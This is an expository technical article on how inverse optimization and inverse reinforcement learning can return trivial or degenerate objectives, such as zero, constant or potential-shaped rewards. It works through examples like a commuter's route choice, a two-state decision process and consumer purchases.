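# Trivial and degenerate objectives in inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning

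## What does it mean to infer an objective from decisions?

Inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for inferring an objective from decisions. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and a set of options and finds the best option. The inverse methods start with the option somebody chose and find an objective that would explain the choice. Inverse optimization belongs mainly to operations research, and analysts have used it to study decisions such as driving routes, electricity consumption and medical treatments (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). IRL developed in computer science, around agents that act step by step in a changing environment. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which saves people from writing the agent's reward function by hand.

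Someone who cares about nothing is indifferent between all the options, so any choice is optimal for that person. A cost of zero on everything therefore fits every possible decision perfectly, and an analyst who accepts it has learned nothing. Much of the technical work in inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning goes into ruling out this objective and others that are nearly as uninformative.

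### The forward problem and its inverse

The *forward problem* is the optimization problem that the analyst assumes the agent is solving. In the simplest version, a decision is a list of numbers x (minutes spent, dollars paid), and the agent picks the x in a feasible set X with the lowest weighted sum c·x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … . *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) adopts the usual setting, in which the analyst knows the constraints on the agent and lacks only the cost function, here the weights c.

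The *inverse problem* is to find weights under which the observed decision, x̂, comes out best. Its full answer is a set:

C(x̂) = { c : c·x̂ ≤ c·x for every x in X }

This is the *consistent set*. With several observations, the inequality has to hold for each observed decision against every alternative available to the agent at the time, so the consistent set for all the observations is the intersection of the sets for each one.

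When X holds a handful of options, anyone can check the inequalities by hand. When X is a region that linear constraints Gx ≥ h define, it contains infinitely many points and a direct check is hopeless. According to the 2021 survey by Chan and colleagues, early researchers stayed with problems where they could enumerate the alternatives, such as Burton and Toint's work from 1992 on inferring the costs of road or network links from shortest paths. Ahuja and Orlin (2001) then dealt with linear programs in general, using duality. A feasible x̂ is optimal for c exactly when there are non-negative multipliers y, one for each constraint, such that

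Gᵀy = c and c·x̂ = h·y.

The first condition makes the cost vector c a combination of the rows of G. The second sets the multiplier to zero on every constraint that x̂ satisfies strictly. The consistent cost vectors are therefore the non-negative combinations of the rows whose constraints hold with equality at x̂. Both conditions are linear in c and y, so an ordinary linear programming solver can find such a vector. Setting y = 0 and c = 0 always satisfies both conditions.

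### A commuter with three routes

A commuter chooses each morning among three routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and costs $6, route B takes 30 minutes and costs $3, and route C takes 45 minutes and costs $1. The commuter minimizes t × minutes + m × dollars, where t and m are nonnegative weights on a minute and a dollar. The commuter would pay up to t/m dollars to save a minute, so 60t/m is the commuter's value of time in dollars per hour.

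Three records of this commuter's behaviour will come up again and again.

- Data set 1: route B every day.
- Data set 2: route A on one day and route C on another.
- Data set 3: route A on 20% of days, B on 60% and C on 20%.

For data set 1 the consistent set follows from two comparisons. Route B must cost no more than A, so 30t + 3m ≤ 20t + 6m, or 10t ≤ 3m: the ten minutes that A saves are worth at most the extra $3. Route B must also cost no more than C, so 30t + 3m ≤ 45t + m, or 2m ≤ 15t: the fifteen minutes that B saves over C are worth at least the extra $2. If m is positive, dividing through gives

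2/15 ≤ t/m ≤ 3/10,

in dollars a minute, which is a value of time between $8 and $18 an hour. If m is zero, the first inequality forces t to be zero as well. The consistent set is thus every pair (t, m) with a value of time in that range, together with the zero vector (0, 0).

On a graph with t on one axis and m on the other, the set is a wedge with its tip at the origin. It is a *cone*, meaning that multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member. This is because neither inequality has a constant term, so doubling both t and m doubles both sides. Every linear problem of this kind gives a cone because, as Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out, the consistent set is an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries all pass through the origin.

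The data therefore can never identify the scale of the objective. The weights (1, 5) and (10, 50) both put the value of time at $12 an hour, and commuters with either pair make the same choices on these routes or any others. Observing the same choice on more days changes nothing, because each day adds the same two inequalities. Different prices would narrow the range of possible ratios. If the price of route A fell to $5 for a week and the commuter stayed with B, then 10t ≤ 2m, and the upper limit on the value of time would drop from $18 to $12 an hour. With enough variation in prices, an analyst could confine the ratio to a very narrow band, but the wedge would still extend from the origin to infinity.

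Data sets 2 and 3 have no wedge. The average trip takes 32.5 minutes and costs $3.50 in data set 2, and takes 31 minutes and costs $3.20 in data set 3. Route B is quicker and cheaper than either average, so a commuter who put any positive weight on time or money would have done better by taking B every day. In both cases the consistent set contains only the zero vector.

### The same inference when decisions have consequences

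IRL handles decisions that, unlike the commuter's daily choice, affect later options. Its forward problem is a *Markov decision process*, which has finite sets of states and actions. Taking action a in state s earns the agent a reward r(s,a) and moves it to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ₀, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

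A policy's discounted reward can be written as a linear objective, like c·x, by using the policy's *occupancy measure* d(s,a) as the variable. This is the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state s and takes action a, scaled by 1 − γ so that all the entries add up to 1. The discounted reward, scaled in the same way, is r·d, the sum of r(s,a) × d(s,a) over all states and actions. The reward is not linear in the policy's probabilities, because the policy affects which states the agent reaches, and those affect the rewards.

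Only some lists of non-negative numbers are the occupancy measure of a policy. The frequencies have to respect the dynamics, which means that for every state s′

Σₐ d(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) d(s,a).

On the left is the total weight on s′. On the right is the weight it gets from being a starting point, plus the discounted flow into it from all states. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, collect these equations in a matrix M and use a standard result to write the whole forward problem as a linear program:

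maximize r·d subject to Md = (1 − γ)μ₀ and d ≥ 0.

Now the two fields share one notation. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, the admissible occupancy measures take the place of the feasible set X, and the observed policy's occupancy measure d̂ takes the place of x̂. The consistent set, which IRL researchers call the *feasible reward set*, is

R(d̂) = { r : r·d̂ ≥ r·d for every admissible d }.

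This set is also a cone with a dual description. A reward r belongs to it exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a, with equality for the actions the agent takes in the states it reaches. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, which no action exceeds and the agent's own actions achieve.

Because the cone does not fix the scale, researchers usually add a restriction. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The earlier *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) only bounds each reward between −1 and 1, which allows every reward to be zero. Kim, Zhang and colleagues observe that their estimate of the feasible set is therefore never empty, however strict the optimality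 requirement.

The commuter's choice of route is a process with one state and three actions. With a single state, the flow equation reduces to d(A) + d(B) + d(C) = 1, and the occupancy measure is the probability of each route. It is (0, 1, 0) for data set 1 and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for data set 3. With r(A) = −(20t + 6m), and likewise for the other two routes, the conditions for data set 1 are r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(B) ≥ r(C). These are the two inequalities above, so they give the same wedge.

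### Who noticed the problem first

In IRL, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. According to the blog walkthrough *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first issue they raised with this result was that a reward of zero is always a solution. To address this, they preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible, an early form of margin.

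Operations researchers mostly excluded the zero vector with a constraint. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015) state the classical inverse linear program with the absolute values of the costs constrained to sum to 1, both to normalize the inferred costs and to make c = 0 infeasible. Another common approach picks the cost vector closest to a prior guess among those consistent with the observed decisions.

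The two literatures reached these positions largely independently. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu wrote in 2021 that the fields had developed in parallel with limited exchange between them, though that may be changing. The 2026 taxonomy *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* classifies IRL as a branch of inverse optimization and gives a general warning that many objectives can rationalize the same behaviour.

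### Trivial and degenerate objectives

The set of objectives consistent with observed decisions can contain two kinds of defective objective. A *trivial* objective makes every feasible decision optimal. The standard example is the zero vector, and another is a reward that is constant across all states and actions. A *degenerate* objective ranks some decisions above others but leaves the observed decision tied with alternatives that should rank below it.

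The table gives the total cost of each route under four pairs of weights from the consistent set for the commuter who takes B every day.

| Route | (1, 5), $12 an hour | (3, 10), $18 an hour | (2, 15), $8 an hour | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 min, $6 | 50 | 120 | 130 | 0 |
| B: 30 min, $3 | 45 | 120 | 105 | 0 |
| C: 45 min, $1 | 50 | 145 | 105 | 0 |

Under the first pair of weights, B is strictly best. The second and third pairs are degenerate because B only ties with A at $18 an hour and with C at $8 an hour. These two pairs are the edges of the wedge. The last pair is trivial. A constraint on the size of the weights rules out the trivial pair but not the degenerate ones, since rescaling (3, 10) to (3/13, 10/13) makes the weights sum to 1 and preserves the tie.

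Usage in the literature is looser than this. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, "degeneracy" means that a large set of rewards fits the observed policy, whether or not any of them involves a tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues call rewards "degenerate" if they fail to separate the expert from other policies. Their example is r = 0, so the term also covers trivial rewards. They also show that a tie occurs in the linear program when the inequality for v(s) holds with equality at an action the expert never takes. The agent could then switch to that action at no loss, and the expert's policy may no longer be the only optimal one.

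The phrase "should beat" in the definition involves a judgement. A commuter who values time at exactly $18 an hour is indifferent between A and B, so taking B every day is optimal for them, and optimality alone cannot rule out the $18 figure. An analyst may doubt that figure because a truly indifferent commuter would probably have taken A now and then, but this is an assumption about how people break ties. In other records, a tie is necessary to explain the behaviour, because an agent who randomizes between two actions in the same state can be optimal only if the two are equally good.

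There is also no sharp line between a degenerate objective and the objectives close to it. With weights (2.99, 10), which value time at $17.94 an hour, the objective value is 119.7 for route B and 119.8 for route A. The routes are no longer tied and B is the unique best choice, but a three-second error in A's travel time would be enough to reverse the ranking.

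## Which objectives make every decision optimal?

Suppose route B costs the commuter $4 instead of $3, and nothing else changes. With the weights (1, 5), which value time at $12 an hour, route A has a total of 20 + 30 = 50, route B has 30 + 20 = 50 and route C has 45 + 5 = 50. All three routes tie, so this objective is as trivial as (0, 0), even though both weights are positive and $12 an hour is an ordinary value of time.

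An analyst could easily miss this. If the commuter takes B every day at the new price, then B must be at least as good as A, which gives 10t ≤ 2m, and at least as good as C, which gives 3m ≤ 15t. Apart from the zero vector, only weights with t/m = 1/5 satisfy both, so the analyst would report a value of time of exactly $12 an hour. A commuter who alternated between A and C, or chose a route at random each morning, would produce the same figure. Only one who always took A, or always took C, would produce a different result.

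The $12 figure comes from the set of available routes. At the new price, all three routes happen to satisfy minutes + 5 × dollars = 50, so any objective proportional to minutes + 5 × dollars has the same value for every route.

### Objectives built from the constraints

The same construction works whenever the feasible decisions satisfy linear equations. Write the equations as Mx = b, pick any list of numbers v with one entry per equation, and set c = Mᵀv. Then for every feasible x

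c·x = v·(Mx) = v·b,

which does not depend on x. In the commuter's case M is the single row (1, 5), b is 50 and v is one number. Taking v = 0 gives the zero cost, so zero is one member of a family with as many dimensions as there are independent equations.

Costs of the form Mᵀv are usually the only trivial ones. Suppose the decisions are non-negative lists x with Mx = b, and some feasible x has every entry above zero. From that x, an agent can move a little way in any direction z with Mz = 0 and remain feasible. A trivial cost must not change along any of these directions, so it must be a combination of the rows of M, which is Mᵀv for some v. If the constraints instead hold some entry of x at zero, the cost on that entry can be anything, because it never affects the total.

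Adding Mᵀv to any cost vector changes the cost of every decision by the same amount, v·b, so comparisons between decisions stay the same. If c is in the consistent set, so is c + Mᵀv for every v. In the original example, with B at $3, the wedge has its tip at the origin because the three routes do not lie on a line, so zero is the only trivial pair of weights. With equality constraints, the tip becomes a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space.

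The analyst's choice of features can create trivial objectives too. If the commuter's cost also included a weight k on "makes a trip", a feature that equals 1 for every route, then (0, 0, k) would be trivial at any prices.

### Rewards that cancel out over time

In IRL there are always equality constraints, because the occupancy measure has to satisfy the flow equations Md = (1 − γ)μ₀, one for each state. In the notation of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, the entry of M for state s′ and the pair (s,a) is 1 if s′ = s and 0 otherwise, minus γP(s′|s,a). The trivial rewards are therefore

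r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where v assigns a number to each state. Under such a reward every policy has the value v(s) from state s.

In reinforcement learning, adding a term of this form to a reward is called *potential shaping*. The term is usually written γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ equals −v. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Engineers use it to give a learning agent hints without changing the task. A trivial reward is a reward of zero with potential shaping applied.

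Take two states and two actions, "stay" and "go", where "go" moves the agent to the other state. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let v = (10, 0). The formula gives these rewards:

- state 1, stay: 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1
- state 1, go: 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10
- state 2, stay: 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0
- state 2, go: 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9

The agent has no reason to prefer any action to any other, although anyone reading this list would guess that it prefers to leave state 1 and stay in state 2.

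| Behaviour from state 1 | Rewards at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Go, then stay in state 2 | 10, 0, 0, … | 10 |
| Go, come back, then stay | 10, −9, 1, 1, … | 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 = 10 |
| Alternate for ever | 10, −9, 10, −9, … | 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10 |

Each round trip in the last row earns 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 in discounted terms, but looping brings no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that transitions around a cycle can carry positive shaping rewards, but the discounted sum reduces to the same boundary term for every policy. This corrects the claim, sometimes made, that a cycle earns nothing under potential shaping. Here the 1.9 makes up for the delay. After the round trip the agent is back in state 1, where the future is still worth 10, but the two-step delay discounts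 that to 8.1.

A constant reward is the special case in which v is the same in every state. With v = (10, 10), the formula gives a reward of 1 for all four pairs. A constant reward k corresponds to v(s) = k/(1 − γ), as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the commuter's choice of route is treated as a process with one state, constant rewards are the only trivial ones. If the analyst infers a separate reward for each route, the trivial rewards are those with r(A) = r(B) = r(C). If the rewards must have the form −(20t + 6m) and the corresponding forms for the other routes, with B back at $3, they are equal only when t = m = 0.

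Skalse and Abate also settle whether the list is complete. They let rewards depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Assuming the agent can reach every state, they prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to the rewards for different next states that preserve their expected value. Multiplication leaves a zero reward unchanged, so the trivial rewards are those made by applying potential shaping to zero and adding any term that depends on the next state and has an expected value of zero. If the agent cannot reach some state, rewards in that state can also take any value.

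Their paper contains a practical test, which computes the value function V of any policy under the candidate reward and replaces each r(s,a) with r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). A trivial reward becomes zero everywhere. If the last reward in the example were −8 instead of −9, V under the policy of always staying would still be (10, 0), and the four adjusted rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1. The reward (1, 10, 0, −8) therefore ranks policies exactly as a reward that gives 1 for going from state 2 to state 1 and 0 for everything else.

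In this example, two of the reward's four dimensions, one for each state, have no effect on which decisions are optimal. Restricting the size of the reward does not remove them (a later section explains why). For example, adding 9 to each entry gives (10, 19, 9, 0), which is still trivial. Dividing by 38 then satisfies the requirement of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues that rewards be non-negative and sum to 1.

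A nonconstant reward defined on states and actions is trivial only for particular dynamics and a particular discount factor. Suppose the four rewards stay the same, but "go" from state 1 now fails half the time and leaves the agent in state 1. Staying is still worth 10, but trying to go until it works is worth V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, or about 18.2, so the agent should now try to leave. An analyst who had inferred this reward in the first environment would firmly predict that the agent tries to leave in the second, with no evidence for that prediction.

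### Running costs with nothing to minimize

The same family exists in continuous time. *Inverse optimal control* is the problem of inferring a running cost, which accumulates along a path, from the paths a system takes. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) gives a trivial solution less obvious than a cost of zero. In its example, an agent must bring a point with position x to 0 and can take any amount of time. The agent chooses the point's velocity u, and both x and u must stay between −1 and 1. The running cost −2xu is a trivial solution to this problem.

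Because u is the rate of change of x, the cost −2xu is the rate at which x² falls. The total cost of any trip is therefore the starting x² minus the final x², and the final x² is always 0. From x = 0.5, going straight to 0 costs 0.25. Going out to x = 1 first costs −0.75 on the way out and 1 on the way back, for the same total. The total doesn't depend on speed either, so every feasible path is optimal. Here x² has the same role as v(s) in the two-state example. Pauwels and colleagues object that such solutions have no physical interpretation, because they do not depend on the observed paths.

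For a system that moves with velocity f(x,u), the general recipe is to choose any smooth function v that is zero at the permitted end points and use −∇v·f as the running cost. The total cost is then the decrease in v, which is the same for every path from a given starting point. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) lists this family and another that comes from conserved quantities. If the dynamics force every path to satisfy g(x,u) = 0, then g² is a running cost that is zero on every path. For a vehicle that can only travel at unit speed, (‖u‖² − 1)² is such a cost.

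Rouot and Lasserre restrict the search to costs that are a sum of squares in x plus a sum of squares in u, with no terms that mix the two. For the moving point, this excludes −2xu. But if the polynomials can have degree four in u, the restriction still allows (‖u‖² − 1)², which is trivial for a vehicle with unit speed because it is always zero.

### Consumers who want nothing

Economists encountered this problem in revealed preference theory, which infers a consumer's utility from purchases at various prices. A utility function that assigns the same number to every basket of goods is consistent with any purchases. Sydney Afriat, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967), and Hal Varian, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), therefore looked for *non-satiated* utility functions, meaning that near any basket there is another that the consumer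 likes better.

Without the assumption of non-satiation, no record of purchases could contradict utility maximization. Suppose that in week 1 bread costs $1 and milk $2, and a consumer buys one loaf and two bottles for $5. In week 2 bread costs $2 and milk $1, and the consumer buys two loaves and one bottle for $5. The second basket would have cost only $4 in week 1. A non-satiated consumer could have used the spare dollar to buy something better than that basket, so the first basket must be strictly better than the second. The same reasoning in week 2 makes the second strictly better than the first. No non-satiated utility function fits both weeks, but a constant one does. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record fits some non-satiated utility function exactly when it contains no contradictory cycle of this kind, of any length.

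Non-satiation rules out constant utility but not every trivial objective. In week 1 alone, suppose utility is loaves + 2 × bottles, which is the basket's value at that week's prices. This utility is non-satiated because more of either good always increases it. But every basket that uses up the $5 has a utility of 5, so any way of spending the money is optimal. This utility again has the form Mᵀv, with the price list as M. A second week at different prices rules it out, because a consumer with this utility would spend everything on milk at week 2's prices.

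### When a constant is not trivial

A constant reward is trivial in a process that never ends because the entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1, so a reward of k on everything gives r·d = k for every policy. If episodes can end early, the total depends on how long they last. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 a step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 over three steps and 10 over an episode that never ends. A positive constant therefore gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode, while a reward of −1 a step gives it a reason to finish as fast as it can.

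In a process that ends, a reward that looks constant is k until the end and 0 afterwards. If the analyst adds an explicit final state in which the agent keeps collecting k, all policies again have the same value.

Kostrikov and colleagues described how this affects imitation learning in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). In the adversarial methods they studied, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output is used to compute the reward. One common formula makes every reward positive and another makes every reward negative. With the positive formula, a simulated walker whose episode ends when it falls over collects rewards just for staying upright, even if its gait is nothing like the expert's. In a task that the expert finishes quickly, the same formula encourages the learner to delay finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues call this *reward bias*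 and address it by learning a reward for the final state too.

Potential shaping has the same weakness. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping a reward adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to its return over T steps, where γᵀ is γ to the power T. The term for the last state vanishes only as T goes to infinity. In the two-state example, shaping the zero reward gives a return of v(s₀) − γᵀv(s_T). If the episode stops after one step, staying in state 1 earns 10 − 9 = 1 and going earns 10, so the formerly trivial reward now has a unique best action. A standard convention, reported in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, which removes the last term whenever the agent stops.

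The same effect occurs in shortest-path problems without discounting. Suppose one road goes directly from start to finish at a cost of 5, and another route uses three roads that cost 1 each. The three-road route is optimal, with a total cost of 3. Adding 2 to the cost of every road raises its total to 9 and the direct road's to 7, so the direct road becomes optimal. The ranking changes because the constant is added once per road and the routes use different numbers of roads.

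The trivial costs on a road network again have the form Mᵀv. Each junction has a number v, and a road's cost is v at its start minus v at its end. If the junctions along the three-road route are numbered 6, 4, 2 and 0, each of its roads costs 2 and the direct road costs 6, so both routes cost 6. Adding 6 to each route's original cost gives 9 and 11, which preserves the gap of 2.

### Why no experiment can exclude indifference

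Varying the environment removes many trivial objectives, as it did with the price of route B, the unreliable "go" action and the second week of shopping. Amin and Singh (2016) studied the limits of this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner chooses a series of environments and watches an agent act optimally in each. Rewards depend only on the state, and two rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. They prove that this happens exactly when the two rewards differ by a positive scale and a constant shift. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. A non-constant reward can still be trivial in one environment, for instance where the agent's actions have no effect, but in some other environment it will make some policies better than others.

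The constant reward survives every such experiment, however many the learner tries, because an indifferent agent is acting optimally whatever it does.

Amin and Singh show that if an algorithm is guaranteed to return a constant reward whenever the agent's true reward is constant, it must return the wrong reward for every other agent. Take an agent with any non-constant reward R and record its behaviour. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all actions, so it could behave in exactly the same way. The algorithm must therefore return a constant reward for this record, even when the true reward is R.

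Amin and Singh respond by redefining success so that an algorithm must recover every non-constant reward up to scale and shift, but may return anything for an indifferent agent. Under this definition, they show that a learner free to choose any dynamics needs a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. These experiments eliminate the ambiguity between different non-trivial rewards. Rouot and Lasserre give an example of this ambiguity in which a point must leave a disc. The best path goes straight outwards whether the running cost is 1, the distance from the centre or any power of that distance. None of these costs is trivial, but the observed paths are not enough to identify the right one.

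The redefinition is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what an agent wants, assuming it wants something. But the algorithm will also attribute preferences to an indifferent agent. For the commuter who takes B every day at $3, it would return a value of time between $8 and $18 an hour, even if the commuter had picked B once at random and stuck with it out of habit.

The argument also assumes that an indifferent agent may behave in any way. If analysts instead assume that indifferent people choose at random, they can test for indifference. For example, a commuter choosing among three routes with equal probability would take route B five mornings in a row with probability 1/243. Entropy terms build the assumption of random choice into the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) explains that each reward then has a single optimal policy,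 although potential shaping still leaves that policy unchanged.

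## Why is the trivial objective often the best fit to real data?

A trivial objective fits any record exactly. When the data are clean, other objectives do too. For the commuter who takes route B every day, every pair of weights in the wedge fits as well as (0, 0) does. But real data contain errors, and often only a trivial objective exactly fits a decision that is slightly off an optimum. The usual measures of misfit also shrink as the objective is scaled down, so a solver that searches for the best-fitting objective may return zero.

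### Decisions inside the feasible region

Suppose an agent minimises c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ over the unit square, and the analyst observes it choosing the centre, (0.5, 0.5). If c₁ were positive, the agent could have lowered its cost by moving left, and if c₁ were negative, by moving right. So c₁ must be zero, and by the same reasoning so must c₂.

The same argument applies to (0.01, 0.5), which is just inside the left edge. At (0, 0.5), on the edge, the agent cannot move left, so any cost (c₁, 0) with c₁ ≥ 0 fits. If c₁ is positive, the cost is degenerate because it makes the whole edge equally good. At the corner (0, 0), any pair of non-negative costs fits, and if both are positive, the corner is the only optimum. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove more generally that only a corner of the feasible region can be a unique optimum of a linear problem.

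The classical inverse linear program excludes zero by fixing the size of the costs. Chan, Lee and Terekhov show that it then has no solution for an observation in the interior, even one very close to the boundary. If the region is bounded, the program has a solution for every observation outside it. With the observation (−0.1, 0.5), the costs (5, 1) and (5, −1) both satisfy the duality conditions once rescaled, although they disagree about whether the agent wants less of x₂ or more. The conditions only require the observed total to equal the lowest total available in the square, and an infeasible point can match that total by accident. An error of 0.1 outwards can therefore give conflicting answers, while the same error inwards gives none. Chan, Lee and Terekhov address this by moving the observation to the nearest face of the region.

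A linear model almost never predicts an interior decision. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the feasible region is bounded and the cost vector comes from a distribution with a density, the optimum is a single corner with probability one. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, list three reasons why observed decisions may not match a model's predictions: the agent's true objective may not be among the candidates, the measurements may be noisy, and the agent may settle for a decision that is good enough. They expect such imperfections in most applications.

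Even a record containing only corners can have this problem. If the agent chooses (0, 0) one day and (1, 1) the next, the first choice requires both costs to be non-negative and the second requires both to be non-positive, so only zero fits both. With a linear cost and an unchanging feasible region, the average cost of a record's decisions equals the cost of their average, so an objective fits the whole record if and only if it fits the average decision. Here that average is the centre of the square, which only the zero objective fits.

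### Experts who take every action

In IRL the same thing happens when the expert sometimes takes each available action. Under a feasible reward, the expert's own actions achieve the value v(s) of each state it visits exactly, a condition known as *complementary slackness*. If the expert takes every action in every state it visits, the equality holds for all of those pairs, so

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

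This is the formula for a trivial reward. States the expert never visits make no difference, because an expert who tries every action eventually reaches every state that any policy could reach from the same start.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit formula for the feasible rewards over a finite horizon, and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends a similar formula to settings where the analyst does not know the discount factor. In both, a feasible reward is a trivial reward minus a penalty. The penalty, which contains all the information about the expert's preferences, is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for actions the expert never takes.

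In the two-state example, suppose the expert always goes from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. The feasible rewards can then include a penalty for staying in state 1 and another for going back from state 2. If the expert stays in state 1 once in a thousand visits, the penalty for staying must be zero. If it also leaves state 2 once in a thousand visits, the penalty for going back must be zero too, and only trivial rewards fit exactly.

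### Why these are one result

Both cases follow from one argument. Let x̂ be a decision with some slack in every inequality constraint that isn't forced to hold with equality, and let x be any other feasible decision. From x̂, the agent can move slightly in the direction directly away from x and remain feasible. If x had a higher cost than x̂, this move would lower the cost. If x had a lower cost, the agent could choose x instead. An objective that makes x̂ optimal must therefore give x the same cost as x̂. This holds for every feasible x, so the objective is trivial.

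In the unit square, the decisions with slack in every inequality are the interior points. In a Markov decision process, the inequalities are d(s,a) ≥ 0, and the policies with slack in all of them take every action in every state they reach. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues describe the feasible reward set as the *normal cone* of the set of occupancy measures at d̂, restricted to rewards of a fixed size. The normal cone at a point contains the directions in which no feasible point lies further out. At an interior point of the square, it contains only zero. Occupancy measures, however, lie in the flat space defined by the flow equations, so their normal cones always contain the directions perpendicular to that space, which are the trivial rewards Mᵀv.

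We can picture the commuter's routes the same way, as points with minutes on one axis and dollars on the other. The average trip over any period then lies in the triangle with corners A, B and C. Data set 3 uses all three routes, so its average is strictly inside the triangle, and only the weights (0, 0) fit it exactly, even if the analyst allows negative weights.

### Losses that shrink with the objective

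Since an exact fit is usually too much to ask, analysts choose the objective with the smallest misfit. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proposed measuring the misfit by the *suboptimality loss*, which for a linear cost is

ℓ(c) = c·x̂ − min { c·x : x in X }.

This is how much worse the observed decision is than the best feasible one under the candidate objective. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x̂ is optimal for c. With linear costs it is convex in c, which makes it easy to minimize. The same quantity appears in inverse reinforcement learning with rewards in place of costs, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues call it the suboptimality gap.

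Under the weights (1, 5), route B costs 45 and routes A and C cost 50 each, so the loss is 5 on every day the commuter takes A or C. The table gives the average daily loss when the analyst rescales these weights.

| Weights (t, m) | Predicted route | Loss on data set 2 | Loss on data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 50) | B | 50 | 20 |
| (1, 5) | B | 5 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0) | any | 0 | 0 |

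The first three rows describe the same commuter, who values time at $12 an hour and makes the same choices. Their losses differ only because ℓ(kc) = kℓ(c) for any positive k, a property called *homogeneity*. Shrinking the weights therefore shrinks the loss, which reaches zero at (0, 0) for any data. On data set 1 the whole wedge also has zero loss, but on data set 3 the zero vector is the only minimizer. Adding a fixed margin, as the augmented suboptimality loss does, stops the loss from scaling in proportion to the weights.

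A sensible reward can fit worse than a trivial one in the same way. In the two-state example, suppose an expert gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, but takes the wrong action 10% of the time in both states. Starting from state 1, the expert's expected discounted total is 7.29, while a perfect agent would get 9. The expert's true reward therefore has a loss of 1.71, while the trivial reward (1, 10, 0, −9) has a loss of zero.

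An older measure uses the optimality conditions directly. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, write the unknown objective as a weighted sum of known functions and compute how far each observation x̂ is from satisfying the conditions. For a linear cost c and constraints Gx ≥ h, there are two kinds of residual. The first, c − Gᵀy, should be zero if the multipliers y explain the cost. The second, yᵢ × (Gᵢx̂ − hᵢ) for each constraint i, should be zero if only binding constraints have nonzero multipliers. The method chooses the weights and multipliers together to minimize a penalty on these residuals.

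At the centre of the unit square with the cost (1, 0), the useful multiplier is the one on x₁ ≥ 0. If its value is y, the residuals are 1 − y and 0.5y, and the sum of their squares has a minimum of 0.2 at y = 0.8. Shrinking the cost to (0.1, 0) lowers the minimum to 0.002, and with zero cost and zero multipliers the sum is 0. Keshavarz and colleagues point out this all-zero solution and the case where the known functions can combine into a constant. They accept that a constant objective may sometimes be the right answer, but in most of their applications they have prior knowledge that rules it out.

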